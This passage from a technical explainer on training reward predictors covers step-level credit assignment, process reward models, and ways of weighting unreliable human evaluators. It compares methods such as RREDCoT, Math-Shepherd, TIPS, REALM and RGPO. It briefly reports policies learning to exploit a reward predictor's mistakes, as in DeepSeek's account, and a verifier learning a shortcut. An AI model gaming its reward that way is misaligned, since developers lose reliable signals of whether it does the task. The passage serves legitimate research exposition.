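5. It rescales the credits and uses them to decide how strongly training adjusts each segment.

For example, if the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.20 to 0.50 during a segment, that part of the segment's credit is +0.30 before rescaling.

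Ielanskyi and colleagues compared RREDCoT with GRPO, a standard algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and adjusts every token of an answer by the same amount. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 69.2% before this training. GRPO raised the score to 85.0% and RREDCoT raised it to 90.8%. RREDCoT also did better on three other test sets, but GRPO did slightly better on the 2025 AIME, with 60.0% to RREDCoT's 58.3%.

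An AIME test has only 30 questions, so the 5.8-point gap on the 2024 test is fewer than two questions. The two training runs also appear to have scored final answers differently. The results are encouraging, but they don't show exactly how much the redistribution contributed. Training also took 1.5 to 2 times as much computing as GRPO.

The method needs a correct answer and usually a worked solution for each training problem. If a problem has several very different solutions, a model making good progress on one of them may become less likely to write the reference solution, and its good steps then lose credit. Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates could be nonsensical when this happens, but expect such cases to be rare in mathematics.

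### Finishing the attempt many times

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) popularized a way to label steps in mathematical solutions without human labellers. A language model writes several continuations, often called rollouts, from the end of each step, and a program checks their final answers. The share of correct answers becomes that step's label for training a step-level predictor.

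In the rectangle problem, line 6 has the wrong signs. Suppose that 6 of 8 continuations from the end of line 5 reach the correct answer, 26, but only 2 of 8 do so from the end of line 6. These counts can produce three different labels for line 6:

| Type of label | Calculation | Label for line 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in success rate | 2/8 − 6/8 | −0.50 |
| Success rate afterwards (soft label) | 2/8 | 0.25 |
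| Whether any continuation succeeds (hard label) | At least 1 of 8 | Correct |

The change estimates the step's advantage, which is the better reward according to the theory. The hard label, which *Math-Shepherd* also uses, marks the faulty line as correct. The two successful continuations may have corrected the mistake or contained a second mistake that cancelled it.

Eight continuations also give a rough estimate. If line 6 made no difference and half of all continuations succeeded, a gap of at least four successes in either direction would still occur about 8% of the time. Even with only eight per line, labelling ten lines of one solution requires 80 extra continuations.

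The compute needed rises quickly as reasoning gets longer. Estimating values this way for 30 AIME questions, with up to 40 segments per solution, took Ielanskyi and colleagues 100 GPU-hours. Stopping the continuations early to save time discarded many that would have reached the correct answer.

Rollouts also require a way to return to the same point in an attempt. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) points out that feeding the same text back to a model does not restore the outside world. This hardly matters for the rectangle example, but if an agent has already changed a web page, a continuation from the old text may face a different situation from the original attempt.

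Training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on *Math-Shepherd*'s step rewards nevertheless raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 77.9% to 84.1%. As with RREDCoT, a program could check every answer against a key.

### A promising step may still be wrong

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, found that predictors trained on rollout labels generalised less well and were generally worse at finding mistakes than those trained on labels from people or from a language model acting as a judge. Rollouts measure whether a particular model can still reach the correct answer, so the labels depend partly on that model's ability. A label can be wrong because a strong model recovered from an incorrect line or a weak one couldn't finish from a correct line.

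*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that illustrate the problem. They come from ProcessBench, where a predictor has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The F1 score, from 0 to 100, combines accuracy on solutions with an error and solutions without one. The two predictors below started from the same Qwen model.

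| Training labels | School problems (GSM8K) | Hardest problems (OmniMath) | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (*Math-Shepherd*) | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| People (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The datasets differ in their problems as well as their labels, so the labels may not account for the whole gap. But the pattern fits the explanation in *The Lessons*, since a model's failure to finish a hard problem is weak evidence of whether the last step was correct.

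To address this, the Qwen team kept only solutions where the rollouts and a judging model agreed on the location of the mistake. A predictor trained on this data scored 78.3, but it was also about ten times as large as the two in the table. The filtering makes rollouts more useful but requires a second source of step labels.

### Reading step rewards from a model's probabilities

The predictor that Uesato and colleagues trained on final answers had learned to judge individual steps without any step labels. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) turns this side effect into a method. It starts with two copies of a language model and leaves one unchanged. Training adjusts the other so that the following score is high for correct solutions and low for incorrect ones:

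score = β × log(probability under the trained copy / probability under the original)

The constant β scales the reward. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given what came before, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum. The score for a whole solution therefore splits exactly into scores for its steps, called implicit process rewards. With β = 1, if the original copy gives the faulty line 6 a probability of 0.40 and the trained copy gives it 0.10, the line's reward is log(0.10/0.40) = −1.39. If the probability of a sound line rises from 0.50 to 0.60, that line's reward is +0.18.

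Yuan and colleagues reported better results on competition mathematics than a rollout-based method, using less than 1/38 of the training data. They measured how well the rewards helped to choose among finished solutions. Fan and colleagues later tested the same idea on finding the first mistake, where it did much worse. Their version, trained on 197,000 solutions labelled correct or incorrect, averaged 41.5 on ProcessBench. The same language model scored 63.8 without further training when they asked it to check each step in writing.

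The results are compatible, because scores that add up to a good total can still divide it wrongly among the steps.

### Rewarding a written check for its final verdict

Fan and colleagues propose a different method, TIPS. Given a problem and a solution, the predictor writes out its reasoning, labels every step as valid or invalid, and then states whether the whole solution is correct. Its training reward is 1 if this final verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of whether the step labels are right.

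In one example, a solution evaluates 0 raised to a huge power as 1, on the grounds that any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1. An untrained model checked the solution step by step, identified that it had applied the rule backwards, and rejected the answer. Fan and colleagues reasoned that such checks should lead to correct verdicts more often, so rewarding correct verdicts should also encourage careful checking.

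They compared several methods on the same 4-billion-parameter model. One was SCAN, a recent method that tries to remove noise from rollout labels.

| Method | Training labels | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Written check, no training | None | 63.8 |
| Implicit process rewards | 197,000 solutions marked correct or incorrect | 41.5 |
| SCAN | Step labels from rollouts | 61.7 |
| TIPS | 3,200 solutions marked correct or incorrect | 77.7 |

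A version of the model designed for longer reasoning improved from 60.3 to 85.2 with TIPS. Written reasoning seems to be essential, since training improved the model's score by 13.9 points when it wrote out its thoughts before giving labels, but by only 0.7 points when it didn't. The advantage over the other two trained methods may therefore come largely from the written reasoning, which those methods did not use.

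Fan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much the written thoughts must reveal about the steps. In words, with every quantity in bits:

information about the steps ≥ uncertainty about the outcome before thinking − uncertainty due to wrong verdicts − uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the steps are known

Suppose half of all solutions are correct and a glance gives no clue which ones, so the first term is 1 bit. If the verdict is wrong 10% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits. In mathematics the steps nearly determine the outcome, so the third term is close to 0 and the thoughts must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If someone who knew the steps would still guess the outcome wrong 20% of the time, the third term would be 0.72 bits, and the bound would be negative and guarantee nothing.

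This result is weaker than it may appear, because when the steps determine the outcome, even "something here is wrong" counts as information about the steps. Identifying which of ten lines contains the first mistake, or that none does, can take up to 3.5 bits. The proof therefore doesn't explain why TIPS finds the right line, and the evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

One of those experiments used an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its verdicts on whole solutions improved quickly, but its ability to find the first mistake peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues think the model learned a shortcut for recognising wrong solutions. They suggest stopping training when verdicts no longer improve and the written thoughts become shorter.

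The method also helped less with agents that use tools, where the longer-reasoning model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. These agents often fail because they skip a necessary action or gather too little evidence, and then no single step they took is clearly wrong.

### One label for a bag of steps

In multiple-instance learning, a label applies to a collection of items, and the learner must work out what each item contributed. For example, a hospital might label a whole tissue sample as cancerous without marking the cancerous cells. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) treats a trajectory as such a collection, called a bag, and its steps as the items.

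The usual sum of step rewards is the simplest version of this idea. Early and colleagues add a memory, because the value of a step can depend on previous steps. In one of their tasks, reaching a treasure earns points only if the agent has already collected a key, but the recorded state contains only the agent's position. Their network updates its memory at each step and predicts a reward from the memory and the current step. It then adds up the rewards to predict the label.

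On the key task, the network's average squared error for whole attempts was 0.39, compared with 7.76 for a network without memory. An alternative design predicted the running total and took differences between successive predictions, much as RUDDER does. Its error for whole attempts was slightly lower, at 0.36, but its error for single steps averaged 0.010, compared with 0.001 for the main design. That single-step error varied a lot between runs, but the alternative showed a similar weakness on other tasks.

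In all five tasks, a program labelled each attempt with its exact total reward, which people find hard to give. To imitate mistakes, Early and colleagues swapped labels between attempts. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before their main network did as badly as the memoryless one did with perfect labels.

A reward network with memory could be especially helpful with human labels, because people tend to remember an experience by its most intense moment and its end. The network can learn this bias, but an agent trained on its rewards may concentrate on the peak and the ending. Early and colleagues leave open whether an agent should follow the bias or correct for it.

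### Finding the step that made an attempt unacceptable

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) uses a simpler label, which records only whether an attempt stayed within acceptable limits. It assumes that a violation cannot be undone, so the probability that an attempt is still acceptable cannot rise as the attempt continues. Its network gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the probability that the whole attempt is acceptable.

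| Step | Factor | Cost, −log(factor) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1.204 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.030 |
| Whole attempt | 0.28 | 1.265 |

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum of costs, which standard algorithms for safe reinforcement learning can limit. If the developer wants at least 90% of attempts to be acceptable, the average total cost must not exceed −log(0.9), or about 0.105. The cost of step 3 alone is more than ten times that limit, so training teaches the policy to avoid that step.

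Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated control tasks in which a program rejected an attempt once its hidden cost exceeded 25. With 1,000 labelled attempts per run, TraCeS kept the average cost within the limit on all 12 tasks, while a simpler method with the same number of labels did so on two. On some tasks, this caution lowered the score. For a two-legged walking robot, the policy earned about 1,660 points, compared with 2,680 for an algorithm that knew the true costs and the limit.

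The step costs that TraCeS learned usually peaked near the moment when the hidden cost passed 25. This helps predict the verdict, but the last of 26 equally unsafe actions is no worse than the first, so Low and colleagues describe the learned costs as a practical substitute that does not necessarily match the true ones. For long attempts, an evaluator can narrow down when the violation happened by also judging the early part. If an attempt is acceptable up to step 20 but not up to step 40, the violation happened between steps 21 and 40.

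A small study also tested TraCeS with human feedback. A person watched the simulated robot HalfCheetah and labelled whether it fell within 150 steps. With only 100 labelled attempts per training run, TraCeS produced policies that avoided falling more often than those of two competing methods, even though one of them was given the permitted cost. This shows the method can work with a person's verdicts, at least on one task. But almost anyone can see a robot fall, so the study doesn't test verdicts on mistakes that are hard to notice.

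### Why DeepSeek dropped step-level predictors

In their 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason through reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's researchers listed step-level predictors among their unsuccessful attempts. They gave three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be too poor, and people cannot label enough steps by hand.
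- A policy learns to exploit a predictor's mistakes, and retraining the predictor takes more computing and complicates the whole process.

The DeepSeek-R1 paper says that step-level reward predictors can help choose among finished answers or guide a search, but concludes that the benefit is too small to justify the extra computing in large-scale training. The model instead learned to reason mainly from automatic checks of its final answers.

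The report gives no measurements for the failed attempt, so it is better evidence of the practical difficulties than of how well step rewards can work. The first reason it gives is especially strong for long reasoning. Zhang notes that DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens on average for an AIME problem. In a text that long, a model may try an approach, find that it fails and start again, and it is unclear whether the abandoned approach contains wrong steps or was a sensible part of the search.

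Redistribution partly avoids the third problem. In RREDCoT, the checked answer still determines the total reward, so a policy can't gain by producing steps that merely look good to a separate predictor. RED and S2T-RLHF lack this protection because their total reward itself comes from a predictor.

### Answer keys, programs and human verdicts

Very few of these results involved human judgement of the attempts.

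| Source of the whole-attempt label | Methods |
|---|---|
| A game's own score | RUDDER |
| A known correct answer | RREDCoT, *Math-Shepherd*, implicit process rewards, TIPS on mathematics |
| A program with access to the true reward or cost | Early and colleagues' method, TraCeS in its main tests |
| A predictor trained on preferences | RED, S2T-RLHF |
| A person's direct verdict | TraCeS in its small study |

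Rollouts depend on checking many attempts, which takes almost no effort with an answer key but a lot with lay evaluators. Judging the 80 continuations for one ten-line solution would take people far more work than marking the ten lines. A predictor could judge the continuations instead, but its errors would carry over into the step labels.

The key is also unaffected by a confident tone, which can sway lay evaluators. If a preference predictor has learned to reward that tone, RED may give the most credit to a false but confident sentence. If evaluators had approved the answer, TIPS could do worse by discouraging a written check that correctly identified the false sentence, because that check would lead to the verdict "incorrect", which contradicts the evaluators' label.

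## Combining labels from evaluators of unequal skill

When no program can check an attempt, a developer can ask several people to judge it and use the majority's answer. Suppose five evaluators compare the same two clips, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right 84% of the time. If each evaluator is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, so asking five people is worse than asking one.

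### When a majority vote helps

| Each evaluator is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

Adding votes makes the majority more likely to choose whichever answer evaluators already tend to favor. People who guess between two options are right half the time, so accuracy below 50% means that something is misleading them, such as a confident tone.

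Evaluators can have high average accuracy and still be wrong more often than right on some pairs. Suppose they are right 80% of the time on three quarters of the pairs and 40% of the time on the rest. Their average is still 70%, but a majority vote of five is right only 79% of the time. A majority of 25 does no better, because the extra votes raise accuracy on the first group of pairs but lower it on the second.

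By the same arithmetic, it takes roughly nine independent evaluators who are right 70% of the time to match one expert who is right 90% of the time. If everyone needs the same time per label, the expert is cheaper at up to nine times the lay evaluators' hourly pay, or about $65 an hour if they earn the US minimum wage of $7.25. If the lay evaluators are right only 60% of the time, matching the expert takes about 40 of them. On misleading pairs, adding more lay evaluators is not enough to match the expert.

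Collecting several votes on the same pair also uses up labels that could have covered new pairs. A reward predictor trained on one label per pair still averages out random mistakes, because it scores similar clips with the same network. Repeating labels is more clearly worthwhile when the accuracy of each label matters, as in a test set.

A simple vote also ignores differences in skill. If one evaluator is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, the majority is right 79% of the time, so using only the first evaluator's labels would be better. Majority voting can reduce accuracy with real labels too. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to recognise toxic comments using crowd workers' labels. The model was right on 70.8% of test comments when it learned from every individual label, but only 66.6% when it learned from majority votes. The researchers had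 built the pool from the workers who agreed most and least with reference labels, so unreliable workers were unusually common.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Patterns of agreement can reveal who is reliable even if nobody knows the right answers. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara compare the same pairs of clips. Ana and Ben agree on 74% of them, Ana and Cara on 58%, and Ben and Cara on 56%. If their mistakes are independent, and *a* and *b* are the chances that Ana and Ben are right, then

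2 × (Ana and Ben's agreement) − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1)

The left side is 0.48 for Ana and Ben, 0.16 for Ana and Cara, and 0.12 for Ben and Cara. Multiplying the two values that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives (2*a* − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64. So 2*a* − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8, and Ana is right either 90% or 10% of the time. If she is right 90% of the time, Ben is right 80% of the time and Cara 60%. If she is right 10% of the time, Ben is right 20% of the time and Cara 40%.

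Both solutions fit the data perfectly. Choosing between them requires either an outside assumption, usually that most evaluators are right more often than wrong, or a few pairs with known answers.

This calculation needs people to judge the same pairs. A reward predictor can remove that requirement by serving as a common reference. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add one number per evaluator, called trust, to the Bradley–Terry model:

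P(evaluator *k* prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−trust of *k* × (reward of A − reward of B)))

Suppose A's total reward is 1.5 higher than B's. An evaluator with a trust of 1 chooses A 82% of the time, one with a trust of 0 does so 50% of the time, and one with a trust of −1 does so 18% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards and the trust values together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

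If an evaluator with a trust of 1 chooses A, their trust rises at a rate of (1 − 0.82) × 1.5 = 0.27. If they choose B, it falls at a rate of 0.82 × 1.5 = 1.23. The trust of someone who picks at random therefore drifts towards 0, and the trust of someone who keeps choosing the worse clip drifts below 0. Mistakes on pairs with a small predicted difference lower trust much less, which makes sense because anyone can get those wrong.

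### When expertise depends on the question

A single reliability value per evaluator may not be enough. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) point out that an evaluator can be reliable on one part of a task and unreliable on another, so they make reliability depend on both the evaluator and the pair of clips. If the clips differ in reward by 1.5, an evaluator with reliability 1 for that pair chooses the better clip 82% of the time, while one with reliability 0.1 does so only 54% of the time. The learning system is not given these values, so it has to work out which evaluator to ask about which clips.

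They tested how much this matters with four simulated teachers, each an expert on a different region of the possible behaviour. The agents used PEBBLE, the successor to the 2017 system described earlier. Scores are averages over five runs, with standard deviations.

| Who answers | Which pairs the system asks about | Balancing a pole on a cart | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random teacher | Pairs on which the predictors disagree | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
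| The most expert teacher | Pairs on which the predictors disagree | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| The most expert teacher | Pairs of similar clips | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| The most expert teacher | A mix of both criteria | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Asking the right teacher more than tripled the walking score. The gain on the pole task is less certain because scores varied widely between runs.

The researchers tried pairs of similar clips because some comparisons fall outside everyone's expertise. A cardiologist and a dermatologist can each rank two treatments in their own field, but neither may be able to judge whether a heart treatment was handled better than a skin treatment. Showing only similar clips avoids such comparisons, but the pairs tend to differ too little to teach the predictor much, which may be why this method did worse on the pole task.

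The system chose the most expert teacher by looking up the true reliability values. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that this is impossible with real people, so their results show how knowing who is good at what could help, but not how to find that out. They report difficulty in early attempts to solve this problem. Most later methods again use one reliability value per person.

### A separate allowance for guessing

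REALM gives each annotator a value β between 0 and 1. It assumes that the annotator answers as the model would with probability β and otherwise guesses evenly among the *K* possible answers:

P(annotator gives this label) = β × P(model gives this label) + (1 − β) / *K*

This becomes the allowance for slips that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 if there are two choices and everyone has a β of 0.9. REALM learns a separate allowance for each person. Ghiasvand and colleagues use it to train language models that choose from fixed answers, not reward predictors, but a preference between two clips is also a choice from fixed answers.

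If a question has four options and the model gives the annotator's answer only a 5% chance of being right, the formula assigns that label a probability of 0.07 for an annotator with a β of 0.9 and 0.23 for one with a β of 0.1. The probability is higher for the second annotator because someone who mostly guesses will often give answers the model considers unlikely. The label influences the model about one-thirtieth as strongly when it comes from the second annotator.

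On three datasets with real crowd labels, REALM gave the most accurate model in all 12 comparisons, beating the next best method by 2.9 percentage points on average. Its advantage was largest, up to 7.7 points, when each item had only one label, which made voting impossible. On a fourth dataset, labelled by trained raters of similar quality, REALM made no real difference. The gains on the first three datasets probably overstate the usual benefit, because the researchers had again selected the best and worst annotators.

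In simulations with three annotators of known reliability, REALM always ranked them correctly. With five or ten annotators, it ranked them mostly correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.82 to 1.00 depending on the dataset. Its estimates of reliability, β, were less dependable. In one test, one annotator was right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time. On four datasets with three to five options, REALM gave the good annotator a β between 0.84 and 0.98. On PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physics, it gave 0.28. The formula implies 0.8 there, because half of all guesses are right.

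Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that an evaluator who follows the model is hardest to distinguish from one who guesses when there are only two options. This is a serious limitation for reward learning, where most labels are two-way choices. A developer could use the values to rank evaluators, but not to report their accuracy or dismiss everyone below a fixed cutoff.

REALM could train an accurate model despite the weak estimate. In the PIQA test, 63% of the training labels were wrong, and ordinary training taught the largest model to prefer wrong answers, leaving it 26.3% accurate. With REALM, the same model reached 76.5%, close to the 77.8% it reached with correct labels. But the result depended on how quickly training adjusted β. At a slow rate, a medium-sized model learned the errors before β had adjusted enough and reached about 41%, compared with 66% at a faster rate.

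Surprisingly, REALM identified the reliable annotator even though the other two were usually wrong. The language model's earlier training probably helped by making correct answers more likely from the start. A new reward predictor for a robot has had no such training.

### Trusting, ignoring or reversing an evaluator

REALM can ignore an evaluator who is wrong 90% of the time but cannot learn from their mistakes. The method of Hosseini and colleagues can learn from them because it allows trust in an evaluator to be negative. On a two-way choice, an evaluator who is reliably wrong is as informative as one who is reliably right, once the predictor reverses their answers. Such an evaluator might have misread the instructions and clicked on the worse clip each time.

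The drawback is the ambiguity in Ana's example. Reversing every reward and every trust value leaves all the predicted answers unchanged, but an agent trained on the reversed reward would learn to do the opposite of what people want. To avoid this, the researchers start with a predictor that gives every clip a reward of zero. Every evaluator then has equal influence on the first updates, so the majority determines whether the predictor learns the correct or the reversed rewards, and trust values diverge afterwards. They tested this in simulations without an agent, running each mixture of evaluators 200 times.

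| Simulated evaluators | Right direction, starting from zero | Right direction, starting from large random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten evaluators, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable evaluators outnumbered those who gave reversed answers, and about half the time when the two groups were equal in number. Evaluators who answered at random made little difference.

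Hosseini and colleagues then trained simulated robots on labels from four evaluators, one of whom always gave reversed labels. No two evaluators judged the same pair. On a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, agents trained with their method succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for agents trained on the true reward. Plain PEBBLE hardly ever succeeded. RIME, which filters out suspicious labels without considering who gave them, succeeded roughly half as often as the new method.

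In another experiment, a reversed evaluator was more useful than a random one. A walking robot scored 533 after 500 comparisons from two reliable evaluators, two random ones and one reversed one. When a third random evaluator replaced the reversed one, the robot scored 263. The same pattern appeared in three of four such tests, and the difference disappeared with about 3,000 comparisons.

All these evaluators were programs with fixed behavior. When a simulated evaluator reversed only some answers, the method reduced that evaluator's influence instead of reversing it. A real person with a consistent bias would be more like this evaluator. Someone who prefers confident answers is misled when the more confident answer is wrong but is otherwise right, and a single trust value has to average over both cases.

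Relying on the majority is a bigger concern. If most of a crowd overrates confident answers, the fit will treat that preference as correct, so an expert who checks the facts will get a low reliability estimate and have less influence. A few expert-checked comparisons could prevent this if they included cases where the crowd is likely to be misled. Hosseini and colleagues leave such outside checks to future work.

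### Reliability in preferences about language models

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate reliability before training begins. Their July 2026 method, RGPO, needs several labels per comparison and uses a procedure that Dawid and Skene published in 1979:

1. Estimate the true answer to each comparison from the labels.
2. For each annotator, count how often they say "first", "second" or "tie" when the estimated answer is each of these.
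3. Estimate the true answers again, using these counts to judge how much each label reveals.
4. Repeat until the estimates settle.

The counts capture each annotator's habits as well as overall accuracy. If an annotator often says "tie" when one response is clearly better, the procedure treats that person's ties as weak evidence.

RGPO then gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. With a standard setting of the formula and five equally reliable annotators, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51, which is still more than half as much. RGPO also leaves out comparisons it estimates to be ties.

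Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref, where 227 annotators with an average reliability score of 0.65 compared pairs of responses. RGPO classified 29% of comparisons as ties, while a simple average of the labels gave 12%. The researchers used the results for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preferences without fitting a separate reward predictor. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, this raised one model's win rate from 43.7% to 46.6%. A stronger model's win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%, though the model improved slightly on another benchmark. Both benchmarks use automatic judges, so the results don't show whether people preferred the new answers.

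Very low reliability scores mostly belonged to annotators who had given few labels and whose scores had not yet stabilized. A developer who dismissed people for low scores would often be dismissing newcomers. HelpSteer2, the second dataset, doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated everyone in the same position in the list of labels as one person. Gains on that dataset are therefore weak evidence about individual skill.

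RGPO also assumes that each comparison has one true answer. But much of the disagreement in these datasets comes from differences in taste and unclear requests, and an annotator with unusual but consistent taste can score as low as a careless one.

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles conflicting labels by training four reward networks and using another network to weight them for each clip. The four networks can learn different standards of judgement without information about who gave which label. On three groups of simulated robot tasks, this method had the best average performance of those tested. But it cannot identify a careless evaluator, because it does not track who gave each label.

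Chatbot users pose a harder problem because each usually judges responses to their own question, which nobody else judges. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest generating one response with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's response 74% of the time, they will choose it about 37 times in 50 comparisons, while a user who clicks at random will choose it about 25 times and rarely as many as 37.

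In a simulation with 400 users, keeping the most attentive 80% raised the trained model's win rate over its starting version from 60% to 64%. When both responses came from the same model, attentive and careless users looked alike and filtering did not help. The method detects random clicking, but it will count users as attentive if they are impressed by the same misleading answers as the usual judges.

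### Splitting a task into parts that lay people can judge

Weighting helps only if someone in the group can judge the work. A developer can also change the task so that more people can judge it. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) did this by splitting the summarization of a book into summaries of short passages. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs more than six and a half hours to read a 100,000-word novel before judging a summary of it, but checking a summary of a 1,000-word passage takes a few minutes.

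The language model summarises short passages, then combines those summaries into summaries of longer sections, and continues until one summary covers the whole book. At each level, a person compares a summary only with the text it was made from. Training uses these judgements, so nobody has to read the whole book. Unlike a step label, each judgement covers a complete small task with its own input and output.

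Splitting the task made it possible to train on books that evaluators had not read. But when people who had read the books rated the model's final summaries, only about 5% matched the average quality of human-written ones. Many of the others read more like lists of events than coherent accounts of the story.

Local checks can also miss errors that involve several parts. If the model's summary of chapter 2 omits a small clue that matters only in chapter 30, the person checking that summary may reasonably approve it. The person judging the final summary then sees a shortened version that lacks the clue. The approach suits tasks whose parts make sense separately. Someone who can see the whole task still has to choose the parts and check the combined result.

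### Giving evaluators tools

Machine help makes the question easier to answer without changing it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested this while building a large preference dataset for training reward predictors. The same annotators checked three similar sets of response pairs, with different help each time. The score for each set is the resulting predictor's average across several benchmarks.

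| What the annotators had | Predictor's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No newly checked pairs | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it, written by a language model | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a strict checking procedure | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The full procedure required annotators to search the web for factual questions. For code, they had a language model run the program. They could consult models but had to make the final decision themselves. These rules address a problem Hosking and colleagues found, that people approve confident answers without looking them up.

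The sets of pairs contained different examples, and predictors trained on them before the experiment differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 points for people without help could therefore be due to differences in the examples. The gain from the full procedure is much too large to be explained this way, but the experiment does not show which part of the procedure mattered most.

Liu and colleagues found that having language models check the pairs without human guidance improved the predictor by only 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points for human checking. Showing the models similar pairs that people had already checked improved the predictor by 0.9 points more than the models' unaided checking. People's judgements could then guide the labelling of far more pairs than they could check themselves, and the final collection contained 26 million.

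These figures measure the predictor's performance, not the annotators' accuracy. They are from 2025, and newer models might do better without human guidance. A person who relies on a model's opinion can adopt its mistakes, and if everyone consults the same model, a majority vote will no longer cancel those mistakes. Tools that let people check something themselves, such as a search engine or a program they can run, carry less of this risk than a tool that recommends an answer.

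### Using noisy labels only to guide exploration

All these methods try to make labels good enough to serve as a reward. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023) instead limits the damage from bad labels. Its method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), is for tasks with a known goal, such as moving an object to a certain place. Evaluators judge which of two situations the agent has reached is closer to the goal.

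A predictor learns from these comparisons, but its scores do not become the policy's reward. HuGE works in a loop:

1. The predictor picks a situation from the agent's past experience that seems close to the goal.
2. The agent tries to return to that situation, then explores from there.
3. The policy learns from the recorded attempt which actions led to which situations.
4. People compare some of the new situations, and the predictor updates.

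The third step needs no human judgement. If the agent turned left and reached a window, it has learned how to reach the window, even if it was trying to reach the door. If evaluators wrongly say the window is closer to the goal than the corridor is, the agent will waste time near the window, but the policy will still learn correctly how to get there, and the agent can use that later. In the 2017 system, the same mistake would make reaching the window rewarding in itself.

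The researchers collected feedback from 109 non-experts in 13 countries. Simulated robots learned multi-stage navigation and manipulation tasks from such crowdsourced comparisons. People could answer at any time because the agent kept exploring with the latest predictor. The researchers also trained real robots with occasional human feedback.

*Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (2023) describes a follow-up system, GEAR, for training real robots. A simulator can return a robot to its starting position at once, but in a laboratory someone usually has to do it by hand. GEAR lets the robot continue from wherever it ends up, so it must also account for which promising situations the robot can currently reach. Remote, untrained people use a website to compare pictures of the robot's progress. The robots learned in the real world without hand-written rewards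 or constant resets.

If people consistently send the agent the wrong way, it may still never find the goal, however accurately it records its own movements. The method also needs a goal that the developer can specify as a situation to reach, such as an open drawer. There is no such target for an elegant backflip or a helpful answer, so people's judgements have to define success.

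## Testing what the predictor has learned

When people's judgements are the only definition of success, a developer needs to check whether the predictor reproduces those judgements and whether the judgements were sound. The first check takes little effort, because the developer can compare the predictor's output with labels held out of training. The second requires better-informed evaluators. Some faults appear only after a policy has trained against the predictor.

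### Accuracy on held-out labels

The easiest check is to set some comparisons aside before training and then count how often the predictor gives the higher score to the option the evaluator chose. This catches predictors that have learned little or have only memorised their training labels.

The evaluators' consistency limits the score. If people pick the better of two responses 71% of the time, even a perfect predictor agrees with only 71% of their labels. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) fitted ten language models to HH-RLHF, a public set of preferences from the AI company Anthropic. All ten scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best result rose to 0.84 when the models also received each response's length, toxicity score and similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal. These features may matter to quality, or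 evaluators may use them as a shortcut, and more labels from the same people cannot show which is true.

If evaluators share a bias, this check can favour the worse predictor. In the earlier example, a confident tone led 67% of evaluators to choose the wrong response. A predictor that has learned their bias matches 67% of those labels, while one that scores the correct response higher matches 33%.

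Even with perfect labels, high accuracy can hide a serious fault. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes one of three answers to a prompt:

| Answer | How often the model writes it | True quality | Predicted reward |
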